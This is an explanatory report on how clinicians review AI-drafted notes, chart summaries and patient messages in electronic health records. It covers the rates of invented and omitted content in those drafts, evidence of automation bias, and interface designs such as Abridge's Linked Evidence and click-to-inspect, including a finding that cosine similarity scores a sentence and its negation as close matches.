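# Interface designs for verifying AI drafts in electronic health records

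## What AI drafts contain and what a reviewer has to check

An electronic health record is the software in which a hospital or clinic keeps a patient's notes, medication orders, test results and messages. Language models now write part of that text. The model produces an AI draft, a clinician reads and corrects it, and the clinician then makes it official by signing it or, for a message, clicking "send". Patients depend on the clinician's review to catch errors, and software makers and researchers have tried several screen designs meant to help clinicians catch more of them.

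Regulators also depend on the clinician's review. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *One note in three* that in Great Britain, a program that summarises a consultation does not count as a medical device, provided that a clinician reviews the summary.

### How a draft reaches the record

A visit note usually starts with an ambient scribe, software that records and transcribes the visit and drafts the note. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how this works at Stanford Health Care. The doctor records the conversation with a phone app. Within minutes after the recording ends, the software fills four sections of the note with draft text: history of the present illness, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan. The doctor edits and signs the note, which includes a standard statement that someone notified the patient and that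 a clinician reviewed the text. The statement is evidence of a review but doesn't show how careful the review was.

One program turns sound into a transcript, a second turns the transcript into a note, and either can make errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that in a Dutch-language cardiology clinic, the stomach drug pantoprazole appeared as *plantenzorg* ("plant care"). Most readers would catch that mistake, but a wrong dose of the right drug is harder to notice because it looks like ordinary clinical prose.

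A clinician reviewing a draft visit note was in the room, often only hours earlier, and can compare the draft with memory. Summaries of past records are harder to check. Health systems now use several tools that condense a patient's chart, including one built into Epic, a widely used record system, and Stanford's ChatEHR. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, observe that such a summary is often a clinician's first exposure to an unfamiliar patient. The clinician can then tell a rare but true detail from an invented one only by opening the chart, and charts are long. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) collected notes from 5,000 hospital stays at one academic medical center, which contained 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per stay.

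Parambath and colleagues group discharge summaries, the documents a hospital writes when a patient leaves, with visit notes because the author took part in the care. This reasoning applies only if the physician who signs the summary has followed the patient through the stay.

The third kind of draft is a reply to a patient's question. The model drafts the answer, and the clinician edits and sends it. The clinician may know the patient well or may be covering a colleague's inbox. The patient is less likely to spot a mistake than the next clinician to open a chart.

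### A visit note with four faults

Take an invented patient who sees their regular doctor shortly after a hospital stay. The scribe's draft of the visit note has four faults:

- It lists metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, at 50 mg. The order in the chart is for 25 mg.
- It contains the words "lungs clear". The doctor did not examine the lungs.
- It contains the words "denies chest pain". The patient had reported chest pain on the stairs.
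- It has no mention of apixaban, a blood thinner that the hospital stopped after a bleed.

The first three are unsupported statements, meaning the model either invented them or contradicted the source. Much of the literature calls these hallucinations. The missing apixaban is an omission, meaning the draft leaves out something important in the source.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, divide unsupported statements more finely. A fabrication, such as "lungs clear", has no evidence in the source. A negation, such as "denies chest pain", denies a clinically relevant fact. A causality error supplies a cause that nobody gave, and a contextual error mixes unrelated topics. The metoprolol line fits this scheme less well, since the drug is right and only the dose is wrong. Verma, Bains and colleagues, in *Feasibility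 of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, call this kind of mistake a partial error. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, add the accidental inclusion, something discussed at the visit that the scribe misattributed or should have left out. One scribe in their study recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

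Faults similar to all four also occur in commercial products. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations, some recorded with actors and some scripted, through three commercial scribes. One clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded a dose of 500 mg, half the prescribed maximum. Two products wrote physical examination findings into notes of telephone calls. One patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note recorded both as denied. In another consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note documented a prescription without the allergy status.

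The invented patient's doctor can check the chest pain and the lung examination from memory. The metoprolol dose and the apixaban are in the hospital's records, which the doctor may not have open, so even the person who was there can check only part of a visit note from memory. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that ambient scribes can document only what someone says aloud. The recording therefore sounds the same whether the doctor examined the lungs silently or not at all, and only the doctor knows which happened.

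The missing apixaban is probably the hardest of the four to check. A reviewer can look for support for each statement in a draft, but, as Lin and colleagues explain, an omission offers no fixed set of claims to verify. The reviewer has to go through the chart, decide which facts matter and then see whether the draft covers them. Topaz also notes that the text around an omission still reads coherently.

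### How often drafts contain errors

Asgari and colleagues used an annotation platform they call CREOLA for what they believed was the largest manual count of errors in notes written by a language model. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from mock primary care consultations, 25 under each of 18 set-ups. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript with the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) were unsupported. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) contained relevant content that the note lacked.

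The first figure is a percentage of what the model wrote, and the second is a percentage of everything said in the consultations, relevant or not. The 450 notes averaged about 0.4 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omitted ones each. The doctors judged 44% of the unsupported sentences and 16.7% of the omissions to be major, meaning that they could change diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. There were still more major omissions than major unsupported sentences, 286 compared with 84.

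These rates need caution because all the authors worked for Tortus, which makes a scribe, and the GPT-4 version they used dates from 2023. The 1.47% is also an average over good and bad configurations, not the error rate of any product. One configuration, in which the model first broke the transcript into a list of facts, produced 54 hallucinations in its 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total, while a better prompt produced only one major hallucination.

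Other groups have used different units for their counts. Taylor and colleagues had physicians at the University of California, Davis, judge 356 scribe notes from their own visits. Verma and colleagues broke five simulated intensive care rounds into key clinical elements and checked the notes for each element. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation of emergency department summaries that GPT-4 wrote.

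| Source | Drafts | Unsupported statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 notes, mock consultations | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes, real visits | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes |
| Verma and colleagues | Notes from five simulated intensive care rounds | 2.6% of clinical elements | 15.5% of clinical elements |
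| Lin and colleagues, citing an earlier evaluation | Emergency department summaries | 42% of summaries | 47% of summaries |

The spread is less alarming than it looks, because a low error rate per sentence can mean a much higher rate per note. A CREOLA note had about 29 sentences. If each had a 1.47% chance of being unsupported, and errors were independent, roughly a third of notes would contain at least one. Omissions are the more common error in every row. They were also more common in chart summaries inside the health record. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who gave 147 sets of feedback reported missing information more often than hallucinations. One hallucination was serious, though, because the summary described a patient's moderate aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as severe.

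The strictness of the reviewer can affect the error rate as much as the unit does. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified error in 31.3% of 565 notes from the three commercial scribes. Their reviewers were AI models instructed to reject any suspected error they could defensibly reject, and clinicians upheld nearly all of a small sample of the errors that remained. The team then re-reviewed a fifth of the notes with an instruction that was more lenient about what counted as an error, closer to what a colleague might want fixed before signing. The share of those notes with an error rose from 28% to 97%. A hospital can therefore learn very little from an error rate quoted without its review standard.

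The Veterans Health Administration, the US government's health system for former service members, compared AI scribes with clinicians. Its researchers recorded five standardized primary care visits, and 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, wrote notes from the audio. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes were written by AI, scored them on ten aspects of quality, for a maximum of 50 points. Human notes scored higher in all five cases, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The gap was widest in a case of acute low back pain, where clinicians averaged 43.8 and the scribes 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner. Background noise and a speaker in a medical mask widened the gap.

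The scale behind these scores has a poor record of agreement between raters. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note correlated at just 0.07. A 23-point gap in the same direction as four other cases is hard to explain by rater disagreement alone, but a quality score of 20.3 doesn't show how many statements were wrong. The comparison also used the scribes' unedited drafts. In practice a clinician edits the draft first, and Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that no current research looked at the edited note that goes into the chart.

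Nor are human notes free of errors. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of one error and four omissions per human-written note.

### Four designs and the measure that tests them

Designers have four main ways to help the reviewer. Source links connect a statement in the draft to the passage of the chart, transcript or recording cited as support, so a doctor unsure about the 50 mg could open the order with a click. Flags mark passages that a program classifies as doubtful or unsupported, such as "lungs clear" when the recording of the visit contains no examination. Required acknowledgment makes the clinician confirm each changed medication before signing. It is one example of a forcing step, an action the interface requires before the user can continue. Staged reveal withholds the AI text until the clinician has recorded a judgment or draft, or shows the text part by part. With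 this design, the doctor might record "chest pain on stairs" before seeing the denial in the AI draft.

The main measure of any of these designs is the error detection rate, the share of errors in drafts that reviewers notice and correct. If the doctor in the example corrects the chest pain and lung errors but misses the other two, the rate for that note is two out of four, or 50%. A design works if the rate is higher with it than without it, for comparable reviewers and drafts. Clinicians may also like a tool, trust it or finish sooner with it. Those are real benefits, but a doctor can have all of them and still sign a note that wrongly lists 50 mg of metoprolol. High trust may even go with overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI output that the person could have recognized as wrong.

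Hospitals often have figures on how much clinicians edit AI drafts, but these are not a reliable measure of accuracy. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that clinicians in a trial at Gold Coast Hospital and Health Service in Australia accepted 58% of scribe outputs without modification. At Davis, Taylor and colleagues found that physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. An unedited note may have been correct, or its reader may have missed an error. Heavy editing doesn't necessarily indicate errors either, because clinicians also rewrite drafts to suit the norms of their specialty, as *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* describes. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one Davis physician to 69.3% for another, which probably reflects the physicians' habits at least as much as the drafts'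 accuracy.

When physicians report errors in their own notes, as they did at Davis, they count only the errors they noticed. A detection rate calculated from those reports would be 100% by construction, because the denominator leaves out the errors they missed. To get a true rate, researchers must know what is wrong with a draft before the reviewer opens it. They can add errors on purpose, known as seeded errors, or have other people search the drafts thoroughly first, as the CREOLA doctors did. *CARE* (2026), a study of error flags in medical summaries, includes a measure of this type, the share of hallucinated sentences that its three clinicians removed or rewrote.

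When researchers seed errors in drafts, they know how many there are to find, but the errors can be much more frequent than in ordinary practice. Four errors in one note is far more than clinicians would usually see; going by the CREOLA average, a major unsupported statement appears about once in five notes. People who expect errors look harder for them, so clinicians may well detect a larger share in a study than they would at the end of a full clinic. Researchers also need to count the correct statements that reviewers change by mistake, since a reviewer who deleted every sentence would catch every unsupported statement.

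## What physicians miss when they review drafts without aids

### Eighteen replies, four of them wrong

Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how often physicians correct errors in AI replies to patients when they have only their own reading to rely on. Their paper in npj Digital Medicine, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, describes a simulation with 20 practicing primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician went through 18 patient messages with an AI draft reply to each, edited the replies and "sent" them to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained a significant error, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports:

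- One had a typo in the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

The first two are inaccuracies, which a physician who knows the current vaccination guidance can find by reading the draft closely. The last two are omissions. Advice about stomach viruses can be sound for a child who has one, so to see what is wrong with it, the physician has to work out from the patient's message what the illness might be. That is most of the work of writing the reply.

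A physician got credit for a draft only if the edits removed the error before the message was sent, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes the misses as errors "insufficiently addressed", which suggests that a partial correction counted as a miss.

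By this standard, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error. Only five caught the ketoacidosis. The average physician missed about two thirds of the four erroneous drafts. One physician corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one message with an error.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent any given erroneous draft unchanged. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, another four to eight must have edited the draft and still left the error in. Edits were also a poor guide to accuracy in longer documents. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that residents there edited a smaller share of AI hospital summaries than of physician-written ones, although the AI summaries contained more errors.

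The physicians liked the tool. In a survey after the task, 95% agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 80% that they reduced cognitive workload. Fewer agreed that the drafts were accurate (70%) or safe to use (75%, or 15 people). Only one participant had corrected every error, so at least 14 of those 15 had just sent a patient a faulty message. Their opinion is understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no significant error and the physicians couldn't factor in errors they hadn't noticed.

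### How far the numbers carry

Twenty physicians is a small sample. When 13 of the 20 missed the error in a draft, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 41% to 85%. Even a 41% miss rate would be a problem for a hospital that relies on review. A more serious limit is that the study tested only four errors. With so few, it can't show whether physicians overlook a missed emergency more often than a misspelled drug, because 13 and 15 misses differ by only two physicians.

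The error rate was also high, at four drafts in 18, or 22%. Researchers often raise the error rate on purpose. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* describes a test in which researchers put 127 errors into radiology reports. They used a higher density than the 14.6% they found in 800 consecutive real reports so that they could compare readers with a limited sample. For AI drafts, though, 22% may be close to normal, since Fox and colleagues found an error in nearly a third of scribe notes even with strict reviewers. The simulation's errors do look unusually severe, with two missed emergencies in 18 messages.

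It is hard to tell which way this biases the result. The real detection rate could be lower than a third. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many correct drafts may have made participants less vigilant, and the proportion of correct drafts could be even higher in practice. The real rate could also be higher than a third, because a careless reply in the simulation could not harm anyone, and a physician who knows that the child has diabetes would probably read a message about vomiting quite differently.

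Clinicians with a real inbox can also ignore a draft, and they usually do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the activity logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York City health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. This filters out some errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), which used a language model to find errors in real drafts, counted 0.27 errors per draft in those that clinicians used and 0.69 in the rest. But subtle errors of clinical reasoning, such as failing to escalate care or to consider other diagnoses, made up a larger share of the errors in the drafts that clinicians used. The blood clot and the ketoacidosis were errors of this kind. The count doesn't show how many of these errors clinicians fixed before sending. It suggests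 that clinicians are better at rejecting a draft that looks bad than one that reads well but leaves out something urgent.

The simulation's main weakness is that no physicians answered the same messages without a draft. Some might have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug on their own, and some might have relied on the old vaccination guidance. The study therefore shows that physicians miss errors in drafts, but not how many of those errors they would have made anyway.

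An experiment in mammography comes closer to isolating the effect of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This is strong evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation and later in software that advises clinicians, including on prescriptions. But choosing a category for an image is a narrower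 task than editing a paragraph. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it too lacks a figure for radiologists working without suggestions.

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing the answer themselves, editing an AI draft directly, or telling the model what to change. The drafts were generally accurate, but the researchers still saw automation bias. Instructing the model took less effort than direct editing, but it was less precise and introduced new errors. The number of errors left in a draft can therefore depend on how the interface lets clinicians make corrections, as well as on whether they notice the errors.

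### Edited notes that scored below the drafts

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show that physicians made good drafts slightly worse by editing them. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes by hand for 50 past cases at a large hospital in Seoul. After an hour's break, they went through the same cases in a new order, editing drafts from a small language model that the team had trained on the hospital's own cases. Three other emergency physicians then rated the handwritten notes, the raw drafts and the edited notes from 1 to 5, without knowing which was which.

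| Average rating | Written by hand | Raw AI draft | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing lowered completeness by 0.11 points and correctness by 0.07. Both differences were statistically significant, but they are small and uncertain. The raters saw each raw draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, and may have recognized it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the edited notes no longer differed significantly from the drafts on either measure, though this analysis also had far fewer ratings. The raters agreed only weakly on correctness.

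The lower completeness score may not be a fault. The physicians made the notes more concise, and almost any cut risks losing a point for completeness, even one that a colleague would welcome. Average clinical utility hardly changed, but the edited notes were the most useful when emergency physicians had managed the patient alone, and the raw drafts were the most useful when specialists had been involved. This may be because the physicians cut details of the specialists' advice that the raters wanted to keep, but the ratings can't confirm it.

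The study's evidence on error detection comes from a small audit of the 50 drafts, not from these scores. The audit found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invention, and the least experienced one left it in. That is a good result, but it covers only one error, and the physicians had an advantage because they had written up the same patient by hand earlier.

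For the omissions, the researchers checked the handwritten notes and found that 21 of 36 lacked the same items as the drafts. They conclude that the items were probably unimportant. A more worrying possibility is that physicians who leave something out of their own notes are unlikely to notice when it is missing from someone else's. The audit can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers didn't examine whether the physicians restored the missing items when they edited.

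The tool clearly saved time, cutting the median time per note from 69.5 seconds to 32. The edited notes shared more wording with the drafts than with what the same physicians had written by hand, so the physicians were mostly polishing the model's text. Half a minute is enough to read and tidy a short note, but it leaves little time to compare it with the chart. Other settings may not see the same saving. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a randomized pilot at Kyoto University Hospital, physicians who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute sooner on average than those who wrote from scratch, but this difference could easily be due to chance. They took longer on referrals.

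### Errors that clinicians catch and errors they don't

A trial in a paediatric emergency department has better data on detection because it studied real patients and errors the model made on its own. In *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, Yesil (2026) randomized 153 children to conventional discharge documents or to AI drafts that a clinician reviewed. The analysis covered 117 of them, 58 with AI drafts.

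The model added 22 unsupported statements, and the clinicians removed 18 of them (82%). It also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and the clinicians corrected six (27%). They edited 48 of the 58 drafts but left 20 of the 44 errors in place.

The gap between 82% and 27% is the most useful number here. A clinician who has just treated a child will probably notice if the draft includes a treatment that never happened. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it looks like the sort of term the clinician expects to see there. To catch it, the clinician has to remember the shorthand or look it up. The same clinicians, reviewing the same documents, were good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching the other, which is hard to explain by general carelessness.

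The researchers judged no discrepancy in the final records to be seriously consequential, and families understood the discharge information about equally well in both groups. But the study covered only 58 AI drafts from one department. A sample that small could easily contain no dangerous errors, so it can't show that clinicians would have caught one.

### Whether vigilance can be a safeguard

A year before the patient-message simulation appeared, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argued in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (JAMA, 2024) that health systems should not rely on clinicians' watchfulness to make AI safe. Clinicians can make mistakes when they check AI output.

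The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes an effect called vigilance decrement, in which clinicians using a model that rarely makes errors may become less watchful over time and miss the few that occur. Suppose a model makes serious errors in ten notes out of 100 and clinicians catch 60% of them, leaving four bad notes. A better model makes serious errors in only five notes, but its users have become less watchful and catch 20%, which still leaves four. These numbers are invented, and a real decline in vigilance might be much smaller, but the example shows why a hospital can't infer the safety of its signed notes from the accuracy of its drafts.

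Scribes may already be accurate enough for this to matter, as a commentary in Medical Economics (2026) argues. It discusses the pilot at Davis, where 94.7% of the rated notes were free of serious errors. At that rate, a physician would see a serious error in about one of every 19 notes. One note in the pilot recorded diabetes in a patient who didn't have it, and another listed aspirin that nobody had prescribed.

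The argument that reviewers become less vigilant over time rests on thin evidence. Biro and colleagues offer it as one possible reason for the missed errors, but every participant saw the same share of faulty drafts in a single exercise. To test the idea, researchers would have to give comparable groups drafts with different error rates, or follow the same clinicians for months. The simulation does support the simpler claim that unaided review misses many errors, which may be enough for a hospital deciding whether to rely on a physician's signature.

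One response is to make the review easier. Adler-Milstein and colleagues themselves suggest design strategies to strengthen vigilance, and the paediatric trial also gives this approach some support. If clinicians remove most of the invented statements but overlook abbreviation errors, a screen that showed the original shorthand next to each expansion would make those errors easy to see without requiring clinicians to be more vigilant in general.

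*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), published in the BMJ, is more pessimistic. It argues that clinician review shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors and can't serve as a failsafe for patients. In its example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but the AI rates it as highly suspicious. To overrule the software, the doctor must document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the software turns out to be right. Doctors don't usually have to justify correcting a draft, such as when they fix a wrong dose. But accepting a draft still takes less effort than questioning it, because signing takes one click and checking takes minutes.

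A review tool has to save physicians more effort in finding errors than it takes to use, because anything more to read or click uses the same limited attention the tool is meant to protect. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins Carey Business School, warned in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) that assistive AI can impose an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of AI replies in which errors and superfluous detail left physicians with more editing to do.

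Which tool would help depends on why physicians miss errors, and Biro and colleagues propose explanations that call for different tools. If physicians are short of time, quick access to the source should help. If their attention has drifted, a flag on the doubtful passage might bring it back. Neither tool would help much in the case of the child with ketoacidosis if physicians missed the error because of functional fixedness, in which a plausible answer keeps a person from thinking of others. Every sentence about stomach viruses could have had a sound source, and a physician might have needed to think about the child's symptoms before reading the draft.

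## Links to the recording and the chart: Abridge and click-to-inspect

A physician who doubts a statement in a draft normally has to find the evidence by recalling the visit or opening old notes one by one. A source link takes the physician directly to the evidence. Abridge, a commercial ambient scribe, links visit notes to the recorded conversation. Click-to-inspect, a design from the company Abstractive Health, links summaries of old records to the notes they came from.

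### Abridge's Linked Evidence

Abridge calls its version Linked Evidence. According to Abridge, it works like this in the company's web editor:

1. The clinician opens the note and highlights any text in it.
2. A panel highlights the corresponding passage of the transcript.
3. The clinician double-clicks that passage, or presses Play, to hear the original audio.

The audio matters because the speech recognition program may have transcribed a drug name incorrectly. The note would then match the transcript, and a reader could find the error only by listening to the recording.

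The clinician also decides how much text to check at once. Abridge promised in a 2024 Business Wire announcement that clinicians could trace any word or phrase, so a doctor can highlight just "50 mg" instead of the whole sentence.

Many clinicians use Abridge inside Epic, where the steps are slightly different. In *Clinician Onboarding* (2025), a training guide from the health system Sharp, the clinician records the visit in Epic's phone app, and the draft then appears in the patient's record on the computer. Right-clicking within the draft and choosing "Linked Evidence" opens an Abridge tab beside the note. University of Oklahoma's *Abridge Ambient AI* describes a similar route through a menu in the corner of the note, so in both cases the evidence is hidden until the clinician asks for it.

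Sharp also warns clinicians that they can open the tab only before they sign. Linked Evidence in Epic is therefore a tool for the note's author, and a colleague who later reads the signed note sees the text without the links.

Some text in an Abridge note has no source in the conversation. Clinicians at Sharp can choose how the software writes up the physical examination, and one option, "Expanded Template", writes up an examination even if the clinician says no findings aloud. Sharp compares it to the boilerplate that clinicians already insert with shortcuts. A doctor who uses this setting could easily end up with "lungs clear" in the note after a visit without a lung examination.

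The assessment and plan can also draw on the clinician's previous note for the patient, including its medications. A separate tab summarizes what the software took from that note. The tab is useful, but it could appear to confirm an outdated dose for a patient just out of the hospital. If the hospital halved a dose, the previous clinic note would still list the old one. The software does not use other clinicians' notes, so the tab would not show the hospital's record of the change.

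### How long the evidence lasts

Links to a recording stop working when the recording is gone. Each organization sets its own retention period, as Abridge's *Accidental Recording in Wrong Patient Appointment* indicates, and the periods are short:

| Organization | What it keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente | Recordings | No more than 14 days |
| UC Davis Health | Recordings | 30 days |
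| CPCMG, a medical practice | Recordings and transcripts | 30 days |

The Kaiser figure comes from a spokesperson's statement in The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). The others come from the organizations' pages for patients, UC Davis Health's *Clinical Note-Taking Technology* and CPCMG's *Ambient Documentation (Abridge)*. CPCMG does not consider the recording or the transcript part of the official medical record and does not give patients copies.

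Deleting recordings quickly can protect patients. Kaiser clinicians use Abridge in therapy sessions, and a policy analyst told The Markup that mental health data can count against patients in child custody cases, immigration matters and security clearances. But deletion also means that a Kaiser doctor who is three weeks behind on notes has no audio to check them against. If a patient disputes "denies chest pain" a year later, the signed note is the only remaining account of the visit.

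### An earlier design from Google

Linking a note to its recording is an older idea than the current scribes. Google's *Method and system for generating transcripts of patient-healthcare provider conversations*, a US patent from May 2023 whose earliest filing was in October 2017, describes a screen with an audio player, a transcript and a note. A program recognizes medically relevant phrases in the transcript and puts them into the note. If the doctor clicks "feeling feverish" in the note, the transcript shows where the patient mentioned it, and the doctor can play that part of the audio. The link also works from the transcript to the note.

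In this design, the program copies the phrase from the transcript and can store its location at the same time, so the link records where the text came from. A modern language model writes whole sentences in its own words, so a designer may have to find the source afterward by searching for a passage that resembles the finished sentence. The resulting link shows only where similar text occurs. Abridge's instructions describe what the clinician sees but not which method the software uses. The method behind click-to-inspect is public in some detail.

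### How click-to-inspect finds a source

Click-to-inspect shows a summary of the patient's record on the left of the screen and the source notes on the right. Every sentence of the summary is clickable, with no footnote numbers. Clicking a sentence opens the original note, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it, so the reader sees it in context.

Parambath and colleagues describe how the program chooses the sentence to highlight:

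1. The software that writes the summary stores which note each summary sentence came from. It never combines several notes in one sentence.
2. The program converts that note to plain text and cuts it at line breaks, bullets, dashes and wide gaps. A standard tool then divides the pieces into sentences.
3. A language model called all-mpnet-base-v2 turns the summary sentence and every sentence of the note into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Its training gives sentences with related meanings similar vectors.
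4. The program compares the summary sentence's vector with each of the others by calculating their cosine similarity.
5. It links the summary sentence to the one source sentence with the highest score.
6. If that score is at least 0.70, the program classifies the summary sentence as verified. If it is lower, the sentence counts as unverified, but the reader can still click it.

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

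cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the first number in u times the first in v, plus the second times the second, and so on. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has a length of 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Two vectors that point in the same direction score 1.

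The company's own clinical reviewers chose the 0.70 threshold by looking at matches and picking a value that seemed to separate good ones from weak ones. Parambath and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a formal validation. It is unclear how prominently the screen showed the classification, since participants in their study liked the absence of permanent confidence marks. The label's faults did less harm if readers hardly saw the word "verified", but a designer who copies the method and displays the label should know what it measures.

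### The four faults in both designs

Nobody has published a test of these two designs on the same errors, so the table below is an inference from how they work. It uses the invented patient whose draft visit note has four faults. Click-to-inspect summarizes old records, so in its column the faults are in a later summary of the chart, and the source note is correct.

| Fault in the draft | Linked Evidence | Click-to-inspect |
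|---|---|---|
| Metoprolol 50 mg (the order is for 25 mg) | Leads to anything said about the dose, but the order is not in the recording | Opens the metoprolol line, where the reader can see 25 mg; the score probably passes 0.70 |
| "Lungs clear" (no examination) | Has no true source to show | Opens the closest sentence, perhaps one about breathing; the score may well fall below 0.70 |
| "Denies chest pain" (the patient reported it) | Leads to the patient's own words, which contradict the draft | Opens the chest pain sentence, which contradicts the draft; the score may still pass 0.70 |
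| Apixaban missing | Has no text to highlight | Has no sentence to click |

Linked Evidence should work best for the chest pain. The doctor highlights three words, reads what the patient said about the stairs, and can listen to the recording if the transcript is unclear.

The metoprolol dose is harder to verify. The link can show that the note matches the conversation, but patients misremember their doses. If the patient said "fifty" from habit, the transcript supports the draft, and a doctor who checks the link has more reason than before to sign the wrong dose.

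If a search of the recording finds nothing to support "lungs clear", that is only weak evidence that the AI invented the finding, because the doctor may have examined the lungs without saying anything. The link's main use may be to prompt the doctor's memory.

Suppose the doctor does not remember and signs the note. The scribe's sentence is now part of the chart, and the recording is gone within a month or so. When another program summarizes the chart the next year, it will link "lungs clear" to a signed note with exactly the same words, for a similarity of 1. A source link is only as reliable as its source, and as more notes begin as AI drafts, more of the sources will be drafts that someone once approved.

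### Why a similar sentence may not support the draft

In the click-to-inspect column, two of the faults come with a sentence that contradicts the draft and a score that may mark the draft as verified. A reader who trusts that score has no reason to click, and so may miss the contradiction that clicking would show.

Cosine similarity mostly measures whether two sentences are about the same thing, rather than whether they agree. "Denies chest pain" and "reports chest pain on the stairs" are about the same symptom in the same patient, and models of this kind give little weight to the word that reverses the meaning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from all-mpnet-base-v2, the model in click-to-inspect. Compared with "Global warming is real", the sentence "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, and "There is no doubt that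 global warming is real" scored 0.78. The contradiction scored higher than the agreement, and both would have passed the 0.70 threshold.

Truong and colleagues also tested the model, all-mpnet-base-v2, on NevIR, where each item has two documents and two questions that differ in a negation. The model gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both questions. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, but all-mpnet-base-v2 succeeded 8.1% of the time. A model can score below chance if the negation doesn't affect its ranking, because it puts the same document first for both questions and so gets one of them wrong.

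Other embedding models have the same problem. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, automatically negated ordinary English sentences and compared each with its negation. The similarity scores were between 0.6 and 1 for all the models examined, including all-mpnet-base-v2. In almost a quarter of cases, on average, the models placed a sentence closer to its negation than to a sentence that people had rated as nearly equivalent. Biomedical text seems no easier. In a small test in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021), every model gave higher average scores to pairs of sentences with opposite meanings than to pairs that experts considered highly similar.

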